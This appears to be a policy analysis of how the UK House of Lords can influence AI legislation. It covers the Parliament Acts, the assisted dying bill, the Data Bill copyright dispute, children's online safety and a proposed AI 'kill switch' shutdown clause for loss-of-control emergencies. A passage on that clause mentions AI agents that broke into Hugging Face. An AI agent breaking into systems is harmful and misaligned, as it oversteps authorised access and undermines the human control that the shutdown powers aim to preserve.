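Ministers can reduce the pressure by extending the session, since they decide when it ends. The last one lasted 21 months. They can also abandon the bill. Peers have strong bargaining power only if the government wants its bill more than it dislikes the amendment, so a minor AI bill would give them little.

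The end of a Parliament is a firmer deadline. The present Parliament expires on 9 July 2029 at the latest. A bill that gets its Commons second reading less than 13 months before then, after about 9 June 2028, will be too late to pass under the Parliament Acts before the election. A government that first announced its AI bill in a King's Speech in May 2028 would have only a few weeks to get it to second reading. If it missed that date, the Lords could block the bill for the rest of the Parliament.

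Peers may choose not to use that power. When the Conservative government was trying to pass its bill to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, the Hansard Society pointed out that only nine months of the Parliament remained, so ministers could not use the Parliament Act. The policy was highly controversial and the bill was not in the Conservatives' manifesto. Peers sent the bill back several times, then gave way on 22 April 2024. Campaigners who expect peers to fight harder for an AI licensing clause than they did against the Rwanda bill would need to explain why.

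### The assisted dying bill

Peers did not give way on the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill, which would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live seek help to die. The Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced it as a private member's bill in October 2024, and ministers stayed neutral.

A majority of MPs had approved the assisted dying bill before it reached the Lords. Peers gave it a second reading in September 2025, then set up a select committee to take evidence. When committee stage began on 14 November, they tabled more than 1,200 amendments. According to the Institute for Government's *What has happened to the assisted dying bill?*, the House added extra sitting days and spent 14 days on the amendments. The session ended before peers had finished, and they never voted on whether the bill should become law.

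Lauren Edwards, another Labour MP, came second in the ballot for the new session and brought the bill back. She blamed “a minority in the House of Lords” for talking it out, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Assisted dying Bill reintroduced to Parliament*. Her supporters hoped to use the Parliament Act, but the bill first had to pass the Commons again.

| Commons vote | For | Against | Majority |
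|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | 330 | 275 | 55 for |
| 20 June 2025 | 314 | 291 | 23 for |
| 11 September 2026 | 270 | 286 | 16 against |

The September 2026 vote ended the assisted dying bill, according to *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Pylas, 2026). Opposition fell by five votes from June 2025, while support fell by 44. *UK End of Life Bill falls* (Nugent, 2026) reports that more than 50 Labour MPs did not vote, compared with around 20 on each earlier occasion. Burnham was among them, and said he did not want to influence the debate. Some MPs may have had doubts about the bill by then, and others may not have wanted a long fight with the Lords.

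A government bill would have been much harder to stop in this way. Ministers could have given it more time in the Lords during the week or extended the session. They could also have told their MPs to vote for it when it came back. Leadbeater could do none of this, and Edwards got a second attempt only because she did well in a ballot.

The bill's opponents had reasons for wanting more time. *The Assisted Dying Bill*, by Fox and England, describes a common complaint that such a serious change needed the preparation that goes into a government bill. *Assisted dying revived?*, by Rozenberg, reports that Lord Falconer, who was in charge of the bill in the Lords, tabled 74 amendments of his own at committee stage, some to make the bill workable. That suggests the text needed attention, though it hardly explains 1,200 amendments.

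### What this means for a backbencher's AI bill

Even if MPs passed a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligence, a few determined peers could stop it in the same way, by tabling enough amendments to fill the available Fridays. They would not need a majority or a vote. Peers who have argued against parts of the campaigners' case include Lord Markham and Lord Young.

The Parliament Act would probably not save the bill. Humanists UK (2026), which supports assisted dying, argues that the Act clearly covers private members' bills, and points out that in 1911 MPs rejected an attempt to exclude such bills. That is legally correct, but no private member's bill has ever become law through the Act. Backbenchers twice tried and failed to pass an identical bill in a second session, first on a referendum about EU membership and then on imports of hunting trophies.

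Backbenchers do not control the Commons timetable. England and Fox thought that the government arguably had a duty to provide time for the assisted dying bill if MPs backed it again, and that it could do this while remaining neutral on the policy. Rozenberg, a legal commentator, was less sure, because people would regard a bill rescued by ministers as the government's own, and ministers would then have to make sure that it worked. Either way, the argument for providing time depends on the government being neutral. Burnham's government has openly rejected a ban on superintelligence, so it has no reason to find time for one.

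Drafting mistakes, such as the wrong cross-reference in ControlAI's draft, would be another problem. If MPs passed the bill with a mistake and peers blocked it, MPs could not correct the mistake when they passed the bill again unless the Lords agreed.

The Parliament Act does not protect a private member's bill that starts in the Lords, as Lord Holmes's did. A few opponents can therefore stop an AI bill most easily in the House that is most sympathetic to it. Holmes's bill got through because nobody thought it worth blocking.

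### Should an unelected House press for a ban?

One objection to peers trying to force a ban on superintelligence is that they would be abusing their position, however worried they were. Voters did not choose them and cannot remove them, the government has refused a ban, and Labour did not promise one in its manifesto.

The usual reply is that peers can only ask the Commons to think again. If peers add a ban to a bill, MPs can take it out and have the last word. The only loss is a few hours of debate, from which MPs may learn something. This is a good defence of defeating the government once over the ban, and probably twice.

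The argument that peers are only asking MPs to think again becomes weaker as the session runs out. By May 2028 in the example above, MPs have reconsidered twice and reached the same decision, and peers who keep insisting are threatening to destroy the rest of the bill. The argument is weakest for private members' bills. Peers did not ask MPs to reconsider any particular part of the assisted dying bill, because they never sent it back. MPs did change their minds in September 2026, and some will say this vindicates the delay, but by then the Lords had already stopped a bill that MPs had passed.

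Campaigners can make a better case for licensing than for a ban. Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation, so peers could argue that they were holding the government to something people had voted for. Ministers would correctly answer that the manifesto did not mention licences, but they would find it harder to claim that peers were defying the electorate.

Crossbenchers and bishops who care about the reputation of the House are unlikely to accept that a risk of extinction justifies using every power the Lords has, as some supporters of a ban would argue. Peers who opposed assisted dying also believed that lives were at stake, and if strong feelings about a serious subject were enough to justify overriding MPs, the Lords would lose its restraint on the subjects where it matters most. A ban could not pass without support from well beyond the campaign. Burnham, who wants to replace the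 Lords, would also welcome an example of peers overriding MPs.

### Peers cannot make ministers introduce a bill

Peers need a bill to use any of these powers. The King's Speech of May 2026 included bills on health data, digital identity and facial recognition but no standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Peers can pass a motion regretting this that ministers can ignore. The Salisbury convention restrains peers from blocking what a government promised, but it does not oblige the government to bring it forward.

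Peers could try to attach AI rules to another bill, such as the Regulating for Growth Bill. Its planned sandboxes would be open to AI products, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). An amendment about safety in those sandboxes would clearly be relevant to the bill, but a licensing scheme for every developer of powerful models would be hard to justify as relevant. In the Lords, officials advise on relevance but the House decides, so peers have some room to try. Ministers can make this harder by drafting their bills narrowly.

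The cyber bill gave peers a better opportunity in October 2026, because ministers themselves added AI to it. An amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who opposed the new powers, argued that they went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with penalties for refusing.

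Smith probably overstated what ministers intended. By her own account, the powers would apply to an AI developer through the essential services that used its model, because the developer could count as a critical supplier to an energy company or data centre. In early December the business secretary was still refusing to make independent testing of advanced models compulsory. But even on this narrower reading, the powers brought AI developers closer to regulation than anything peers had secured through their own bills.

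Her complaint about timing is harder to dismiss. The clause arrived at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected peers to have one day, 26 October, to examine it. Much of the detail would follow in regulations, which peers could not amend. According to Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, a Lords committee called for wider cyber security regulation in a report published on 16 November, eight days before MPs dealt with the Lords' amendments. When the report came out, peers had already missed their best chance to widen the bill themselves.

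## Lords amendments to government technology bills

Peers can defeat a government several times in a week without changing the law, because MPs can reverse each defeat. Researchers who study the Lords' influence therefore follow what happens to a bill after the vote.

### How often defeats survive

The Constitution Unit at University College London counts government defeats in the Lords. The record is 128, in the 2021–22 session. In *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords* (2008), Meg Russell and Maria Sciara traced defeats from 1999 onwards through to the final Acts and found that ministers had accepted the substance of about four in ten. That is high for a chamber that nearly always gives way in the end, but it is an average across all subjects. A campaign's odds are probably worse on a policy that ministers have publicly ruled out.

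Peers also change bills without defeating the government. Russell and Daniel Gover examined more than 4,000 amendments to 12 government bills for *Legislation at Westminster* (2017). Ministers had proposed nearly all the amendments that succeeded, but most of the ministers' amendments that changed policy, rather than just tidying the drafting, responded to something MPs or peers had asked for. Typically a peer proposes a change in committee, the minister asks for time to think, and the government proposes its own version at report stage. Ministers avoid a defeat and keep control of the wording, and the peer gets much of the change without a vote.

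A campaign can therefore succeed without winning a division, but its influence is hard to prove because ministers might have made the same change anyway.

The 2024–26 session had examples of most outcomes. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Lords (2025)* (2025) lists 227 decisions, including those that peers took without a vote. On 4 September 2025, MPs rejected all four Lords amendments to the bill removing hereditary peers, the first by 336 to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill*, 2025). But ministers later offered some of the departing members life peerages, a concession that doesn't show up in a count of surviving amendments. Government defeats in the Lords can also achieve nothing. The previous government lost seven Lords votes on its Rwanda bill and still got it passed (Ridley-Castle, *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?*, 2024).

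### Copyright and the Data Bill

The longest fight between the two Houses over AI was about copyright. AI companies train their models on huge quantities of text, music and pictures, whose creators usually cannot find out whether a company has used their work. The government was consulting on a plan to let developers use copyrighted work unless its owner opted out. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher and former film director, tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make developers disclose what they had used.

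| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Peers add Kidron's clauses to the bill by 145 to 126 |
| March | MPs remove them in committee |
| 7 May | MPs reject a Liberal Democrat attempt to restore them by 287 to 88 |
| 12 May | Peers vote for a new transparency clause by 272 to 125 |
| 14 May | MPs remove it by 297 to 168, citing the cost |
| 19 May | Peers vote for a reworded clause by 287 to 118 |
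| 22 May | MPs remove it by a majority of 70, again citing the cost |
| 2 June | Peers ask instead for a ministerial statement and a draft bill, by 242 to 116 |
| 3 June | MPs reject this as unnecessary |
| 4 June | Peers insist on it by 221 to 116 |
| 10 June | MPs refuse again and offer earlier reports |
| 11 June | Peers give way |

Kidron argued that a right is worthless if its owner cannot see when someone has violated it. She told peers on 4 June that by refusing to help, the government was "aiding and abetting" the companies rather than staying neutral (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)). She accepted that AI had creative and economic value, but objected that artists would have to "build AI for free with our work, and then rent it back", in a remark quoted by the law firm BCLP.

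Ministers agreed that transparency mattered but wanted to deal with it alongside licensing and enforcement, once they had studied the responses to their consultation. They objected to "piecemeal" legislation, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*. This was reasonable in principle, but less convincing because the government had already said publicly which option it preferred.

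The wording of an AI amendment can affect whether MPs are able to reject it on grounds of cost. MPs rejected the 12 May clause because enforcing it might require public spending. Kidron then removed the specific enforcement requirements and changed "must" to "may", according to the publishers' association PPA (2025). MPs rejected the new version for the same reason and offered no other, according to UK Parliament's *Commons Disagreement with Lords Amendment with a Reason* (2025). In her third version, Kidron asked ministers only to give their view of the scale of infringement and to publish a draft bill. When it came back to the Commons on 10 June, the chair told MPs that nothing in it engaged financial privilege, so ministers had to oppose it on its merits.

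By that day, the government had already agreed to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted work, and it cut the deadline for both from 12 months to nine. It promised a progress statement in the meantime, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*. The report would also cover models trained overseas and who should enforce the rules, two subjects from Kidron's original amendment (Westminster Brief, 2025). Ministers refused to impose any duty on AI companies or commit to a bill.

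Peers had a strong position in theory, because the bill had started in the Lords and ministers would have had to begin again in the Commons if it fell. On 4 June the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, warned that peers were close to doing something "unprecedented" by collapsing a bill that contained manifesto commitments, including help for bereaved parents who wanted their children's data (Westminster Brief). Kidron and her allies replied that they had no wish to collapse it. This was responsible, but it showed ministers that they could safely wait. Kidron's support had also fallen, from 287 votes on 19 May to 221 on 4 June, while the government's vote barely changed.

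She never split the government's MPs, and Public Whip records no rebels in the Commons vote of 22 May. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservative front bench in the Lords, backed her in the third round (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)), and famous musicians publicly supported her, but ministers could see that they would keep winning in the Commons.

The Data (Use and Access) Bill passed in June 2025 without any substantive provisions on AI and copyright, as the law firm Matheson concluded in *UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes the Lords Despite AI Concerns*, but the reports that the Act required turned out to matter. In the progress statement that December, the government disclosed that only about 3% of respondents to its consultation had backed its preferred option, an opt-out. It published the full report in March 2026 and dropped that preference. In July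 a minister told peers that the earlier plan had not had the support of the creative industry or the technology industry, "or indeed of noble Lords" (UK Parliament).

Ministers rarely give peers any credit for a change of policy, although this minister was speaking to peers. The consultation responses would have embarrassed the government anyway. The Lords' clear contribution was a legal deadline, which stopped ministers from putting off the decision indefinitely. Kidron still did not have the disclosure law she wanted. When a peer asked in the same exchange why the government had not committed to one, the minister talked about work over the summer and beyond.

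### Children, social media and chatbots

Peers had more success on children's use of social media. On 21 January 2026 they voted 261 to 150 for an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have kept under-16s off social media. The amendment came from Lord Nash, a Conservative former schools minister. MPs rejected it in March by 307 to 173, but ministers took powers to impose restrictions through regulations.

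The bill went back and forth between the Commons and the Lords until the last days of the session. Peers defeated the government on another motion by 259 to 180 on 20 April, according to UK Parliament, and again a week later. In July, Lord Clement-Jones told a minister that the government had followed Australia, which bans under-16s from holding social media accounts, and she did not dispute it.

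The Lords vote probably made ministers act faster, but they had announced a consultation the day before, and more than 60 Labour MPs had already written to the prime minister asking for a ban. Kidron had no comparable group of government MPs supporting her on copyright. A minister who tries to overturn a Lords amendment that dozens of government MPs support risks a rebellion in that vote and in later ones.

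The law on chatbots changed in a similar way. The Online Safety Act 2023 was written mainly for social networks and search engines, so it left gaps where a child talks one-to-one with an AI system. Kidron had pressed ministers to close them. In January 2026, people caused a public outcry by using Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. The following month, ministers announced that they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

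Russell and Gover would expect a successful amendment to follow this pattern, in which peers raise a problem, something makes it urgent, and ministers legislate in their own words. The case also shows the method's weakness, because the government took a power to make regulations but had not used it by October. In August Kidron was still trying to find out whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covered chatbots. Her amendment would have added "an AI product or service" to the bill's digital services, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It was a probing amendment, which a peer proposes to make the minister explain the text.

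### The "kill switch" amendment

Campaigners also used the cyber bill to make their first real attempt to put catastrophic AI risk into a government bill. On 18 March 2026, Alex Sobel and other MPs tabled new clause 12 (NC12), which ControlAI had helped to draft. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it, according to lgonza and the co-author. The press called it a "kill switch".

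NC12 would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. They could use these powers only in an emergency, which required reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Someone or something had compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the bill covers.
- An AI system had caused this or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
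- The result was a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. An operator could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the requirements or ordered compensation. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI" (UK Parliament).

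The clause was narrower than its nickname suggests. It covered only AI systems already available to large numbers of people in the UK or to essential services, so it would not have applied to a dangerous model that a company was still testing. Ministers could not have used it against the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer, because they ran on a model with no customers. A shutdown order would also have had no force in an American data centre. The clause said only that regulations "may" confer the powers, so ministers who disliked the idea could have chosen not to write the regulations.

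MPs debated NC12 on 16 June in a group of nearly 20 new clauses, on subjects from food shops to Chinese components. They passed the bill without NC12 the same day, and the bill went to the Lords.

### What peers did with it

Clement-Jones took up the clause and by 14 August had tabled a version that closed some of the gaps. It would cover emergencies arising from any AI system operating from a data centre, released or not, and give companies that deploy AI on a large scale the same duties as data centres. It also set a maximum sentence of two years in prison for the offence, which NC12 had created without a penalty. But the extra subsection changed the numbering, so the safeguards for companies mistakenly referred to the penalties instead of the shutdown powers.

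This was one of ten amendments he had tabled by that date. The others covered matters such as a single cyber regulator and an annual count of reported incidents. A campaign that relies on one energetic peer has to compete with the peer's other causes.

Peers considered the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September. The committee does not hold votes, so a single objection stops an amendment there. Peers' call for emergency powers still got some attention. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported it, along with the response that British firms also needed to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. Ministers could also argue that the bill already let them give directions to regulated organisations in the interests of national security.

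Unlike some other peers with a security background, Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to narrow the bill's definition of an incident, although she had called in January for compulsory reporting by AI companies. One of her amendments would have removed events that "could have had" a significant impact on a data centre. This would spare firms a lot of paperwork, but it would also exclude near misses, which are the most useful warnings if nobody could learn from the worst outcome afterwards.

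On 12 October Narayan announced that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, and a week later they tabled their own clause.

| | NC12 | Clement-Jones's version | Government clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date tabled | 18 March | By 14 August | 19 October |
| Main power | Order a shutdown | Order a shutdown | Inspect AI companies and require tests |
| Who it reaches | Data centres | Data centres and large AI providers | AI developers that supply essential services |
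| Penalty | An offence with no stated penalty | Up to two years in prison | Sanctions |

The last column follows Smith's broad reading of the clause. The government's version is much closer to the parts of NC12 about investigating incidents than to a kill switch. It also resembles another Commons amendment, which would have sent data on AI incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

This is the best candidate so far for leverage on catastrophic risk. MPs and peers asked for AI powers in this bill, and ministers, who had not planned any, introduced some. But the summer's incidents with AI agents came between the request and the ministers' decision. Without the campaign, ministers would probably still have looked for a suitable bill, and this one was available. The earlier amendments may have made it easier for officials to see what the bill could do.

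The shutdown power did not come close to becoming law either. Business Quarter's late-November account of the bill covers incident reports and warnings to customers but not a shutdown power. The bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, too late for peers to add one.

### When ministers give way

| | Copyright | Under-16s and social media | Chatbots | AI emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bill | Data | Schools | Crime and policing | Cyber security |
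| Organised support | Creative industries | Parents' campaigns | Child safety groups | ControlAI |
| Opposition support in the Lords | Conservatives and Liberal Democrats | Conservatives | Ministers acted themselves | A Liberal Democrat spokesperson |
| Support among Labour MPs | No rebels on 22 May | More than 60 asked for a ban | Ministers acted themselves | Sobel and a few others |
| Result | Reports, then a change of policy | Powers, then a change of policy | A power, unused by October | Different powers |

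Every case had a government bill, so having one is necessary but does not explain why some campaigns did better than others. Support from government MPs seems to matter more. The social media campaign had that support and won most of what it wanted within months. Three of Kidron's five majorities in the Lords were larger than Nash's, but without Labour rebels she got reports and had to wait for the policy to change.

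AI risk advocates have some support of this kind. Sobel is a Labour MP, and other Labour MPs signed the September letter. But signing a letter is less risky for an MP than voting against their own government, and ministers have not yet faced a Commons vote on AI that they thought they might lose.

Winning Conservative votes is the more immediate problem. A good turnout of all 79 Liberal Democrats and 32 crossbenchers would give an AI amendment 111 votes, but the government never got fewer than 116 in the copyright dispute. The campaign therefore needs Conservative support, which it cannot assume because the party tends to be suspicious of new burdens on business.

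The campaign also has no equivalent of the musicians, who could describe what AI companies had taken from them, or the parents, who could describe what had happened to their children. People who fear extinction are asking Parliament to act before there are any victims. The incidents of 2026 partly filled that gap, and ministers moved faster after them than they had after two years of briefings. The campaign can have a short, well-drafted amendment ready for the next incident.

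Safety campaigners could also ally with Kidron's supporters, who still want a law that makes AI companies disclose their training data. The safety campaigners want companies to disclose test results and incidents, and a joint transparency clause could cover both. It would bring in the creative industries, which have money, famous supporters and a record of winning Conservative votes. The risk is that ministers would settle the copyright question and postpone the safety disclosures.

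### The regulation for growth bill

The next obvious opportunity is the regulation for growth bill, which includes sandboxes for testing products under relaxed rules. Peers could reasonably propose that no company should get relaxed rules for a powerful model until the AI Security Institute has tested it, or that companies in a sandbox should report near misses. Both ideas would fit the bill's scope far more easily than a general licensing scheme. Ministers can widen a bill's scope when they want to, as they did in May 2025, when MPs agreed without a vote to add copyright and AI to the Data Bill's formal title (TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). Peers who wanted to widen a bill against the government's wishes would have to persuade the House to allow it.

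The political conditions for amending this bill are less favourable than the procedural ones. Ministers want the bill, which gives peers bargaining power, but they want it in order to reduce the burden of regulation. Many Conservatives will agree with that aim, so amendments may not get the votes that carried Kidron's.

A duty to report would be easier to win than a duty on companies. Peers could take the six-monthly reports out of NC12 and ask ministers to publish, within nine months, an assessment of whether regulators can deal with a loss of control, together with the institute's advice. This would cost little, so MPs would struggle to reject it on financial grounds, and the Conservatives could support it without voting for new rules on business. Ministers might still publish a bland document and do nothing, but they would have to publish it by a fixed date, as with the copyright report.
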